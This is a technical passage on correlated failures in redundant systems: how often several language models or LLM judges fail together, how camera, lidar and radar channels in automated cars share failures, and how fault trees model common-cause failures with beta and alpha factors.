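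This calculation requires the correlation between the hidden scores, called the tetrachoric correlation. An earlier version of Chen's analysis instead used the correlation between the fail/pass records, which is lower because reducing a score to a fail or a pass discards information. For two models that each fail half the time, a correlation of 0.78 between hidden scores gives a correlation of 0.57 between their fail/pass records.

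On the mathematics questions, the average correlation was 0.53 between fail/pass records and 0.78 between hidden scores. Using 0.53 gave a predicted all-fail rate of 0.16%, which made the observed rate look 32 times too high. Using 0.78 gives 2.1%, and using each pair's own tetrachoric correlation gives 2.3%. Most of the thirtyfold gap was therefore a mistake in the calculation, and what remains is a factor of a little over two. (The correlation between fail/pass records is still the right one to use in the formula for two components.)

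At the predicted rate of 2.3%, about eight of the 330 questions would be all-fail, but Chen found 17. Because that count is small, the 95% confidence interval for the all-fail rate is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. That is 1.3 to 3.5 times the prediction, without allowing for any error in the prediction itself. A harder set of mathematics problems gave a similar all-fail rate, 13 in 298.

The gap between the actual all-fail rate and the copula's prediction grows with the number of models. There is no gap for two models, because the prediction is calculated from pairs. Chen attributes the growth to questions that every model gets wrong. If 3% of questions are like this, the all-fail rate stays at or above 3% however many models are added, while the copula's prediction keeps falling towards zero. Pairwise correlations cannot reliably reveal such questions, because groups with the same pairwise correlations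 can have different all-fail rates.

### Errors in the answer key

Some of the 17 questions that every model failed may have wrong answer keys, just as many of the photographs that every vision network got wrong had wrong labels. Chen does not describe checking the mathematics keys. If nine of the 17 keys were wrong, the remaining eight failures would match the prediction. Removing those nine questions would also lower the correlations and therefore the prediction, so some excess might remain. Still, the result is sensitive to a few wrong keys because it rests on only 17 questions.

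Incorrect answer keys are common enough to matter. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports label errors in fifteen benchmarks. In one arithmetic problem, Jake brings six balloons to the park and buys three more there, and the key gives the number he brought as nine instead of six. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the pattern of models' answers to flag suspicious questions. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the others. In an image benchmark that Guo examined, the five most accurate models made 42% to 48% of their errors on pictures flagged as mislabelled.

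Wrong answer keys could also explain part of the trend towards similar mistakes among accurate models. As two models make fewer real mistakes, a larger share of their recorded mistakes comes from wrong keys, and on those questions the models give the same answer because both are right.

Grading errors cannot explain every case in which all the models fail. Chen kept only programming problems for which a known correct solution passed the grader. All 18 models still failed on five of these 63 problems, about three times the number predicted from pairwise correlations (90% interval 1.5 to 6.2 times).

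After checking the questions that every model failed, evaluators can sort them using the three categories in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026). Only model errors, where the answer really is wrong, belong in a fault tree. The other apparent failures are grader errors, where the grader rejected a correct answer written in an unexpected form, and benchmark errors, where the question or its reference solution is defective.

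### Nine judges and about two votes

When several judges score the same output, developers often average their scores or take a majority, on the theory that individual errors will cancel. Correlated errors cancel less. Suppose *n* judges have errors with the same variance *σ*² and the same correlation *ρ* between every pair. The variance of their average error is

*σ*²(1 + (*n*−1)*ρ*)/*n*,

whereas for independent judges it would be *σ*²/*n*. The correlated panel is therefore as precise as a smaller panel of independent judges, whose size is the effective number of votes:

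*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n*−1)*ρ*).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent judges. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the effective number of independent judges, *n*ₑ, cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 2 here.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which gives 2.2 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. On 29 of the 51, all nine chose the same wrong label. As a result, unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

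The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On three other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, except for one unstable method whose effect ranged from helpful to harmful depending on the questions. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

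Choosing judges from different families lowered the average correlation only slightly, from about 0.44 within a family to 0.39 across families, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies. The items exaggerate the problem somewhat, because Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagree, and a judge that sides with a reasonable minority counts as wrong. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

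Studies of other panels report similar figures. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimates that 21 combinations of model and prompt, used to label products for online shops, provide 2.6 effective votes. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations among 13 judges of 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third. At those correlations, a panel of any size is limited to about 2.0 and 1.4 effective votes, respectively. The third dataset's reference labels came from GPT-4, and the paper suggests that judges trained on similar material converge on similar scores. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from three companies forecast the same 568 questions with an average error correlation of 0.77, which made them equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Error correlations among human forecasters are usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

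The effective number of votes, *n*ₑ, describes how precise an average is, though *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that this interpretation is direct only if the judges' errors have equal variances. *n*ₑ does not give the rate at which all judges are wrong together. Kohli's judges were wrong 32.5% of the time on average, and two to three independent judges with that error rate would all be wrong on 3% to 11% of items. The observed 5.1% happens to fall in that range, but raising the error rate to the power *n*ₑ gives 8.6%, and the estimate may be less accurate for another panel.

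### Judges that make the same mistakes

A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it tends to approve wrong answers that it would have given itself. Suppose a judge can answer 80 of 100 questions, and a weaker model answers 60 of those 80 correctly. Both are wrong on the other 20. If they give the same wrong answer to 12 of these, the judge scores the weaker model 72 instead of 60. Kim and his co-authors found this pattern throughout the HELM data when they used one model's answers to grade the others. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a correct answer as wrong if its own answer is wrong.

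Language model judges tend to give higher scores to models that resemble them, so excluding models from a judge's own company does not solve the problem. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. They measured each model's similarity to the judge separately, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. The average correlation between scores and similarity was 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because accurate models deserve higher scores and also resemble accurate judges, but a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after they controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice versions. The study does not prove that similarity causes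 the higher scores, because there is no known way to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities.

Some of a model's apparent favouritism toward its own work is a preference for its style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own programs over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while two other models judging the same programs chose Haiku's about 64% of the time. The difference disappeared once the researchers gave all the programs a uniform style. Reformatting will not help, though, when the judge and the writer make the same mistake about the right answer.

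### Models that review each other's work

A reviewer is useful if the outputs it accepts are more often correct than the outputs it receives. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call this difference in accuracy verifier gain. If a model is right 70% of the time, and a reviewer accepts 90% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones, then 91% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 21 percentage points. If the reviewer instead accepts 60% of the wrong answers, the gain is only eight points.

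Across 37 models and nine sets of questions, Lu and his co-authors found that the gain from review was largest when the reviewer came from a different family and smallest when a model reviewed itself. Stronger models accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves and their own family, and slightly fewer from other families. Part of the reason may be that recent models already check their work as they write, so a second check by the same model catches few additional errors.

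When language models review code, the reviewer's ability can matter more than its model family. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems and then review them. The reviewer could rewrite the program but not run it.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
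| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of Claude's faulty programs but broke 13 correct ones. It improved its own programs considerably, so a reviewer from the same family can sometimes be useful. When GPT-5.5 wrote the programs and Claude reviewed them, the best result was still slightly below Claude's result alone, which suggests that much of the gain came from giving the problem to a stronger model.

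Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tried to separate the benefit of a different reviewer from that of a more capable one by planting 150 errors in 30 programs and documents generated by Claude. Two reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review each by Claude and another model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so ability could again explain the result. Planted errors are also an imperfect test because they are not the mistakes Claude tends to make, which a reviewer from the same family should be most likely to miss.

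Models can sometimes recognise mistakes that they routinely make. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 of their own programs, each with a proven security flaw, and flagged 70 as vulnerable. Because every program was flawed, the test could not measure how often the models would wrongly flag a program without flaws.

Reviewers do much worse on larger pieces of work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten recent coding agents 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from 140 software projects, with each request building on the ones before it. On the first attempt, all ten agents failed on 16% of the chains (about 45), whereas fewer than one would be expected if their failures were independent. When agents reviewed finished work, they judged it correctly 53% of the time, close to the rate expected from guessing. Hidden tests, which do not rely on a language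 model's judgment, helped more. Telling an agent that its work had failed these tests and letting it try one repair raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%.

Adding a second reviewer can make the result worse. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), five models reviewed 150 code changes, and none of the models found anything in 19 of the changes. Accepting the findings of two models instead of one added more false alarms than real bugs, because the models mostly found the same bugs.

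### Where combining models helps

Combining models works best when they are about equally good and fail on different questions. Chen tested this with six models of similar accuracy. Three answers from different models beat three answers from the single best model by an average of 2.7 percentage points, and they did better in all 60 of Chen's splits of the data. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated attempts by the best model. On mathematics questions, where the different models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was smaller and not statistically significant.

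A panel with a low effective number of votes is still useful, since two and a half votes are better than one. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* together outperformed every individual judge. A panel is also a reasonable choice when nobody knows which model is best, because finding the best judge requires a set of correct answers, and developers often use judges because they don't have those answers.

With a few hundred labelled questions from the intended use, a developer can estimate the most that combining models could gain before building anything. Chen's rule requires only the best model's accuracy and the number of questions that every model gets wrong. On MATH-500, the lower confidence limit for the share of questions that every model got wrong was 3.0%, so no vote or router could be expected to beat the best model by more than 13.4 points. If the other models share nearly all of the best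 model's errors, the maximum gain will be close to zero, and the money for a second model would be better spent on a different kind of check.

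## Camera, lidar and radar channels that fail together

The camera, lidar and radar on an automated car measure different things, whereas language models that vote on an answer all receive the same question. A camera records visible light, a lidar uses its own laser pulses, and a radar times radio echoes and also measures how fast objects approach. Darkness blinds a camera but not a lidar, and fog that scatters light has little effect on radar. These differences should make independent failure more likely here than in other learned components, but the channels can still fail together because their data pass through many shared stages before the car brakes.

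### From the road to the brakes

Weather and occlusion can both impair two sensors at once. Rain blurs the camera image and scatters laser pulses, so the lidar receives fewer echoes from a cyclist crossing the road. A parked van could hide the cyclist from every sensor on the roof. *SARFusion* (2026) distinguishes weather and lighting, which often affect a whole scene, from occlusion, distance and local sensor faults, which may affect only some objects in it.

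The sensors can also fail together because they are on the same car. Spray can coat the camera lens, the lidar window and the radar cover on a single journey, and a failed power supply can switch off all three. Bumpy roads can move both the camera and the lidar out of position, according to *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025). *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of sensor faults, adds that temperature changes can shift the calibration of both lidar and radar. A lidar's laser can also permanently damage a camera's pixels.

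To combine the measurements, the car's software needs the time of each one and the direction the sensor was pointing. If the camera's clock is wrong by 0.1 seconds, a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second appears half a metre from her lidar echo. If the camera has turned by one degree, an object 50 metres away shifts sideways by almost 0.9 metres. The software may then treat the image and the echo as two objects, or discard one as noise. Possenti and colleagues point out that each sensor still appears to work normally when this happens, and that gradual drift is especially hard to notice.

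A map can be another shared input. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a design from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. The car uses its cameras to find its position on a detailed map, then uses the map to work out the three-dimensional positions of objects in the camera image. If the radar channel used the same position estimate to decide whether the cyclist was in the car's lane, one positioning error would affect both the camera and radar channels.

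Training can also cause camera and lidar channels to fail together. Annotators often mark objects in lidar scans, which show distances directly, and copy the marks into the camera images. Some methods, such as MonoDistill, train a camera network to imitate a lidar network. Possenti and colleagues note that highly absorptive surfaces can return no laser echo. If cyclists in dark clothes are missing from the labels for this reason, the camera network learns to ignore them too, even though they are visible in its images. A test with labels from the same source will not reveal the shared failure.

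All the sensors share the last stages of processing. If the software ignored every object until it had appeared in three successive frames, it would react late to a cyclist even if every sensor had detected her.

### One network or several

The design of the fusion step determines whether the car has several channels or only one. In late fusion, each sensor has its own network, as in the pedestrian fault tree, and a further step merges the networks' detections. In early fusion, a single network receives data from all the sensors and produces one set of detections, so it has no backup. Gottschalk and colleagues therefore conclude that developers can only test such a network directly, whereas they might be able to test late-fusion channels separately if the channels' failures were nearly independent.

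Many recent detectors fall between early and late fusion. They convert each sensor's data into features on a bird's-eye-view grid, which maps the surroundings from above, and one network then combines the grids and finds the objects. In terms of redundancy, this design is closer to early fusion, because every detection depends on that one network.

In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, written for Intel, Mobileye's parent company, Weast (2020) objected to relying on one channel that combines different sensors. Such a channel works well while all its sensors do, but may fail when mud covers the camera lens or metal plates in the road interfere with the radar. Weast proposed two channels, one with only cameras and the other with radar and lidar, each good enough to drive the car by itself.

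Combining the data early has an advantage, though. A faint outline in the image and a few lidar points might each be too weak for a separate detector to report, but enough when one network processes both. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) compares detectors on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, using mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 100. DETR3D, which uses only cameras, scored 34.3. CenterPoint, which uses only lidar, scored 56.3, and one version of BEVFusion, which combines the two in a bird's-eye view, scored 66.9.

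Even when each sensor's data goes through a separate network, a healthy sensor may not make up for a faulty one. Tian and colleagues injected camera and lidar faults into Baidu's Apollo driving system, which processes data from the two sensors separately before merging the results. They ran each simulated journey with and without the faults, and counted only the safety violations that the faults had caused. More than 60% of these violations recurred when they repeated the tests with a real car.

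### Depending on the stronger sensor

When Zhang and colleagues switched off the lidar, BEVFusion's score fell from 66.9 to 0.0, although all the cameras still worked. Six other detectors that combine camera and lidar data also fell to 0.0 or 0.1. With the cameras off and the lidar on, the seven detectors scored between 56.2 and 62.4. The lidar was therefore a single point of failure, even though the detectors had two kinds of sensor. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) also reports that camera-lidar detectors perform substantially worse when data from either sensor is missing or corrupted.

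This dependence, often called modality dominance, develops during training. Lidar measures distance directly, while a camera network has to estimate it. If both sensors work in every training example, the network reduces its errors fastest by taking positions from the lidar. Once those positions are accurate, few errors remain for the network to learn from, so it never learns to find objects from images alone.

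Some networks also use lidar measurements to place the camera's features on the grid, so losing the lidar disrupts the camera data as well. Zhang and colleagues built a detector with two camera pathways, one that uses the lidar in this way and one that doesn't. With the lidar off, the detector scored 0.0 when forced to use the first pathway and 31.6 when forced to use the second.

Developers can reduce the dependence by randomly hiding one sensor's data during training, but this is not enough by itself. It raised BEVFusion's score without lidar only to 12.1 and lowered its score with both sensors to 56.1. Zhang and colleagues got much better results by first training a camera pathway that needs no lidar, then randomly hiding sensors while training the rest. Their detector scored 32.8 without lidar and 68.3 with both sensors. A variant whose training included missing cameras but no missing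 lidar scored only 5.2 when the lidar failed, so developers have to anticipate which sensors might stop working.

*MambaFusion* (2026), a detector trained with some sensor inputs withheld, kept 85.2% of its accuracy without cameras and 67.3% without lidar. Apparently, either sensor can support useful detection if the network has been trained to work without the other.

Which sensor matters most depends on the combination of sensors. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that, in five camera–radar designs, deliberate disturbances to the camera did far more harm than disturbances to the radar. One reason is that the designs filter out doubtful radar data or give it less weight. Such a filter protects the car from false radar echoes but might also discard a correct radar detection when the camera has failed. In *Boosting Instance Awareness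 via Cross-View Correlation with 4D Radar and Camera* (2026), one camera–radar detector performs well on radar alone and another does not, so whether the second sensor works as a backup can depend on the fusion design.

### Weather that affects both sensors

Zhang and colleagues also simulated five levels of bad weather. The simulated fog, rain and snow disturbed the camera images and removed lidar points, and the snow also added false points. Night affected only the cameras. The last column of the table is for their own modification of BEVFusion.

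| Condition | Cameras only (DETR3D) | Lidar only (CenterPoint) | Both (BEVFusion) | Both, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 34.3 | 56.3 | 66.9 | 68.3 |
| Night, level 5 | 2.0 | 56.3 | 62.1 | 63.6 |
| Fog, level 5 | 17.1 | 34.7 | 50.0 | 55.4 |
| Rain, level 5 | 14.9 | 36.7 | 37.4 | 44.0 |
| Snow, level 4 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 7.0 | 12.1 |

The night results are strong evidence for combining physically different sensors. The camera-only detector found almost nothing, but BEVFusion lost fewer than five points. Even in fog, which weakened both sensors, BEVFusion scored well above either single-sensor detector.

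Snow removed this advantage. At level 4, all seven existing fused detectors in the test scored between 6.4 and 7.6, below the lidar-only detector, so the camera data seems to have made detection worse. The modified detector did only slightly better than lidar alone, and better fusion cannot recover information that neither sensor recorded.

*Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports that every detector tested lost more accuracy when heavy fog, snow or motion blur affected both camera and lidar than when it affected only one. *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (2025) tests map-building systems with 13 kinds of disturbance, nine of which affect both sensors.

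A detector can score poorly under two simultaneous faults because one of them is harmful on its own. In *MSC-Bench* (2025), which tests six camera–lidar detectors, losing a camera or some of its frames had little effect alone. Combining either fault with a disturbance called "Cross Sensor" did serious harm, but so did Cross Sensor by itself.

These benchmarks measure the accuracy of fused detectors, mostly under simulated disturbances. A fault tree with separate camera and lidar channels requires the rate at which both channels miss the same object, which accuracy scores do not provide. Possenti and colleagues do not provide this rate either. They judge from how the faults arise that independence holds reasonably well for isolated conditions, such as sunlight that blinds a camera while the radar keeps working, but can break down for software faults, calibration faults and combinations of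 faults. Their examples are single frames with simulated faults, whose severity they have not calibrated against real sensors.

### Mobileye's case for three subsystems

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted sensing errors to cause at most one accident per billion hours of driving. They estimated that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours, a rate a thousand times higher. Demonstrating the target rate directly would take more than a billion hours of recordings, or a year of driving by 3.3 million cars.

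One proposed design uses three subsystems, each built separately and based on a different technology. Each subsystem classifies the current situation as dangerous or not, and the car acts on the majority result. A subsystem can fail by missing a danger or by reporting one that does not exist. The second kind of failure, called a ghost, might make the car brake hard in front of other traffic.

Their argument does not require complete independence. They call two failures "one side *c*-approximate independent" if

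P(both fail) ≤ *c* × *p*₁*p*₂.

With *c* = 1, the subsystems fail together no more often than they would if their failures were independent, and with *c* = 10, they may do so up to ten times as often. The condition sets only an upper limit because failing together less often than independent subsystems would does no harm.

If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most *p*, any pair misses it together with probability at most *cp*². The majority misses it only if at least one of the three pairs does, so the probability of a majority miss is at most 3*cp*². The same limit applies to ghosts, so the total probability of failure is at most 6*cp*². With *c* = 1, the target of one in a billion allows each subsystem to fail about once in 77,000 hours. Demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence would take about 230,000 hours without a failure. This agrees with the paper's estimate that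 on the order of 100,000 examples would be enough, instead of a billion.

Moderate dependence does not make the required testing impractical, because it grows only with the square root of *c*. If *c* is 100, each subsystem needs about 2.3 million hours, still far less than a billion. Shared weather might make *c* this large. Suppose dense fog and heavy snow occur in one hour in a thousand and cause nearly all the failures of two subsystems that otherwise fail independently. Then *c* is about 1,000, and each subsystem needs about 7 million hours.

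Shared blind spots are much worse. If two networks always miss the same cyclists because the same labels were wrong, they fail together with probability *p*, and *c* equals 1/*p*. Every pair of equally reliable subsystems satisfies the definition with that value of *c*, so satisfying it guarantees nothing until someone measures *c* or establishes a convincing upper bound.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give physical reasons, but no measurement, for expecting the sensors to fail in different ways. Radar works in bad weather but can be misled by irrelevant metal objects, whereas cameras are hampered by bad weather but not misled by the metal. This is plausible and agrees with the judgement of Possenti and colleagues. The argument for camera and lidar is weaker. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that fog, rain and snow affect both, but expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to detect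 objects that aren't there, which count as different failures.

But bad weather also makes lidar miss things. Possenti and colleagues list reduced range and fewer points among the effects of fog, rain and snow. Zhang and colleagues simulated fog that only removed and weakened lidar points, and the lidar-only detector's score fell from 56.3 to 34.7. Under the majority rule, if the camera and lidar both miss the cyclist in fog, they would outvote a radar that has detected her.

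Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that a subsystem affected by fog can flag high speeds as dangerous, which makes the car slow down. They argue that ghosts would then do little harm, and a slower car would also have more time to detect the cyclist. But the subsystem has to detect that its view is poor, which is fairly easy in fog but harder when a camera is slightly rotated or the training labels have a gap.

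Weast's version with two channels relies more heavily on independence. If each channel fails once in 10,000 hours, multiplying the failure rates gives one joint failure in 100 million hours, ten times better than Weast's target of one in 10 million. With a failure correlation of 0.01, the channels would fail together about once in 990,000 hours. Weast uses a similar rate, one in a million hours, as an example of what society might not accept, because a fleet of a million cars would have an accident every hour. The design meets its target only if the correlation is below about 0.0009. Weast assumes the channels are independent and does not estimate their correlation.

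### From 15 billion kilometres to half a million

Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much redundancy could reduce the testing needed. On German roads in 2019, one person died for roughly every 250 million kilometres driven. They wanted automated cars to be ten times safer, and allowed perception errors to cause half of the remaining deaths, which is at most one death per 5 billion kilometres. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence takes three times that distance, or 15 billion kilometres, without a death. With one labelled image for every 10 metres, that is 1.5 trillion images.

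If two subsystems fail independently and either can prevent the accident, each can be allowed to fail about once in 71,000 kilometres, because the probability that both fail in the same kilometre is then about one in 5 billion. Testing both then takes about 520,000 kilometres, or 52 million frames, a reduction by a factor of about 28,700.

At a failure correlation of 0.01, the joint probability is close to *ρp*, so each subsystem may fail only once in 50 million kilometres.

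| Test | Distance | Labelled frames | Labelling cost at €0.775 per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system, directly | 15 billion km | 1.5 trillion | €1.2 trillion |
| Two independent subsystems | 520,000 km | 52 million | €40 million |
| Two subsystems, correlation 0.01 | 370 million km | 37 billion | €29 billion |

A correlation of 0.01 therefore raises the requirement about 700-fold, to 37 billion labelled frames. That is about a fortieth of what testing the whole system directly would need, but it is still hardly practical. Gottschalk and colleagues measured a correlation of roughly 0.25 for networks given different views of toy digits. At that level, two subsystems would need about 0.9 trillion frames, and redundancy would reduce the testing by less than half. They caution that their toy results do not apply directly to real cameras, lidar and radar.

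Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge that several of the inputs are guesses, including the distance between useful frames, the extra safety that people will demand and the share of the risk allowed for perception. With the most demanding choices, including stricter statistical confidence, the direct test needs 23,000 trillion frames. Two independent subsystems would then need 99 billion frames, which is no longer practical either.

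The factor of 28,700 also depends on the distance over which failures are counted. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate failure probabilities per kilometre, so two failures count as joint if they occur within the same kilometre. If the calculation used 10-metre frames instead, the two subsystems would need only about 5 million labelled frames, a tenth as many, with no change to the car. Independence is also less plausible over such short distances, because successive frames are so alike. The 40-fold saving at a correlation of 0.01 does not involve squaring a probability, so for a given correlation it does not depend on the distance used.

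### The cost of proving a low correlation

A developer who wants to rely on the smaller test has to show that the correlation is low enough. The full saving requires a correlation about as small as each subsystem's failure probability, which is roughly 0.000014 in the best case. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that showing this would take about as much data as testing the whole system directly, even if the true correlation were zero.

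Their formula relies on a normal approximation that works poorly for such rare events, but simple counting gives the same conclusion. Suppose the developer wants to show that the lidar channel fails during at most 1% of camera failures. This takes about 300 camera failures with no lidar failure among them. If the camera channel fails once in 50 million kilometres, collecting 300 failures takes 15 billion kilometres, the same distance as the direct test. A less reliable camera channel would produce failures sooner, but the lidar channel would then have to work during a larger share of them, so the total distance would not change.

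Developers can find failures faster by testing in the conditions that cause them. For example, they could drive in fog and snow, and weight the results by how often such weather occurs, to estimate how much the channels' failures overlap in those conditions. These tests would reveal little about overlap from causes nobody thought to test, such as a gap in the labels.

A large fleet could also easily record whenever the camera and lidar channels disagree, but these records would omit the failures that the channels share. Checking earlier frames after an object comes close would recover some shared misses. For example, if both channels first detect a cyclist at 10 metres, the earlier frames can show that both should have detected her at 40 metres. This check is not triggered if neither channel ever detects her, so someone has to find her in the recording by other means.

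## Representing shared failures in a fault tree

An AND gate that combines only the channels' separate failures implies that those failures are independent. An analyst who doubts this can add the shared causes to the tree as basic events, include a general allowance for unlisted causes, or replace the gate with a joint failure probability measured in tests.

An invented example makes these methods easier to compare. A car has a camera, a lidar and a radar channel, and it brakes only if at least two of them report a pedestrian. Each channel misses 1,000 of every million pedestrians. If the misses were independent, the car would fail to brake for about three in a million. But shared causes make all three channels miss the same 40 pedestrians in every million, and make the camera and lidar miss another 60 whom the radar detects. The car therefore fails to brake for at least 100 in a million.

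### A basic event for each shared cause

Suppose engineers trace 25 of the 40 misses to road spray on all the sensors and 15 to a faulty clock that all three channels use. They trace the other 60 misses to fog. Each cause becomes a basic event, and an OR gate joins these events to the voting gate:

```
Majority misses the pedestrian
└─ OR
   ├─ S: spray blinds all three sensors        0.000025
   ├─ T: clock fault disrupts all channels     0.000015
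   ├─ F: fog defeats camera and lidar          0.00006
   └─ AT LEAST TWO OF THREE
      ├─ C: camera misses for its own reasons  0.0009
      ├─ L: lidar misses for its own reasons   0.0009
      └─ R: radar misses for its own reasons   0.00096
```

C, L and R exclude the misses that S, T and F already cover, because the tree would otherwise count them twice. If the remaining misses are independent, the voting gate contributes about 2.5 misses in a million and the shared causes contribute 100. The total is about 102.5 in a million, or 34 times the figure for full independence.

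A shared-cause event is usually less probable than the condition behind it. For example, if fog surrounds 0.6% of pedestrians and makes both channels miss 1% of those, the event has a probability of 0.00006, which is the value in the tree.

A shared cause belongs above the gate only if it defeats the system by itself. If the car braked whenever any channel reported a pedestrian, either spray or the clock fault alone would still cause a miss, but fog would not, because the radar would still work. It is safer to put the same event F under both the camera and the lidar and have the software compute the minimal cut sets. The tree then remains correct if the voting rule changes.

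The explicit method shows engineers what to fix, but it covers only the causes they have thought of. If C, L and R still had a failure correlation of 0.01, the voting gate's contribution would rise from 2.5 misses in a million to about 12 if the extra joint misses involved all three channels, or about 30 if they involved only two.

### The beta factor and the alpha factors

The beta-factor model makes an allowance for shared causes without naming them. It divides a component's failure probability *p* into a shared part, *βp*, and an individual part, (1−*β*)*p*. For two equally reliable components,

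P(both fail) ≈ *βp* + ((1−*β*)*p*)².

In the tree, the shared failure becomes a basic event above the AND gate with probability *βp*, and the probability of each component's own failure event falls to (1−*β*)*p*. When failures are rare, *β* nearly equals the failure correlation. With *p* = 0.001 and *β* = 0.1, the formula gives a joint failure probability of about 0.000101, as the covariance identity did for a correlation of 0.1.

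According to PTC's software manual *Beta Factor Model*, a common cause in a larger group makes every component fail at once. Chen uses the same structure for language models. With probability *π*, all the models fail together, and otherwise each fails independently with probability *α*₀. The probability that all *m* models fail is therefore *π* + (1−*π*)*α*₀*ᵐ*.

In the car, the camera and lidar each share 100 of their 1,000 misses with another channel, and the radar shares 40. The average is 80, so *β* = 0.08. With a single parameter, the model cannot distinguish causes that make two channels fail from causes that make all three fail, so it treats all 80 as misses by all three channels. It predicts that a majority vote would miss 82.5 pedestrians in a million, which is too few. For a car that brakes when any one channel reports a pedestrian, it predicts 80 misses, which is twice the correct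 number.

IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for safety-related electronic systems, partly corrects for this. It defines beta for a pair, then multiplies it by 1.5 for two-out-of-three voting and by 0.5 when one channel of three is enough. The pairs in the car share 6% of their failures on average, so the corrected predictions are about 92 and 30, respectively.

The alpha-factor model has a separate parameter for each number of components that fail together. O’Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, describe it as one of the most widely adopted models. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission supports it with a failure database and software. The factor *αₖ* is the fraction of failure events in which exactly *k* of the group's *m* components fail. A particular set of *k* components then fails together with probability

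*Qₖ* = *k* / C(*m*−1, *k*−1) × (*αₖ*/*αₜ*) × *p*,

where C(*m*−1, *k*−1) is the number of ways to choose a component's *k*−1 partners, and *αₜ* = *α*₁ + 2*α*₂ + … + *mαₘ*.

In the car, a million pedestrians produce 2,760 misses by a single channel, 60 by exactly two and 40 by all three. That makes 2,860 events, so *α*₁ = 0.965, *α*₂ = 0.0210, *α*₃ = 0.0140 and *αₜ* = 1.049. The formula gives *Q*₂ = 0.00002 for each pair and *Q*₃ = 0.00004 for all three channels. The majority then fails with probability

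3*Q*₂ + *Q*₃ + 3*Q*₁² = 0.00006 + 0.00004 + 0.0000025 = 0.0001025.

| Method | Majority misses, per million | All three miss, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 3 | 0.001 |
| Explicit shared causes | 102.5 | 40 |
| Beta factor, 0.08 | 82.5 | 80 |
| Beta factor, corrected as in IEC 61508 | 92 | 30 |
| Alpha factors | 102.5 | 40 |

The alpha formula has a second version for staggered testing, in which operators test the components at different times instead of together. The probability estimates depend on the test scheme (Degonish, 2026, *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*). Channels that all process the same scene correspond to non-staggered testing, the version used above. Putting the same alpha factors into the staggered formula would give about 48 misses in a million, less than half the correct number.

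The alpha factors match the explicit tree here, but they treat the three channels as interchangeable, so they spread the 60 fog misses evenly over the three pairs even though all 60 belong to the camera and lidar. If the manufacturer removed the radar and let either remaining channel trigger the brakes, the alpha factors would predict 60 shared misses in a million instead of 100. Treating channels as interchangeable suits a row of identical pumps. Guidance from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the components in a common-cause group as usually alike in mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. Designers who combine different sensors are trying to avoid that similarity.

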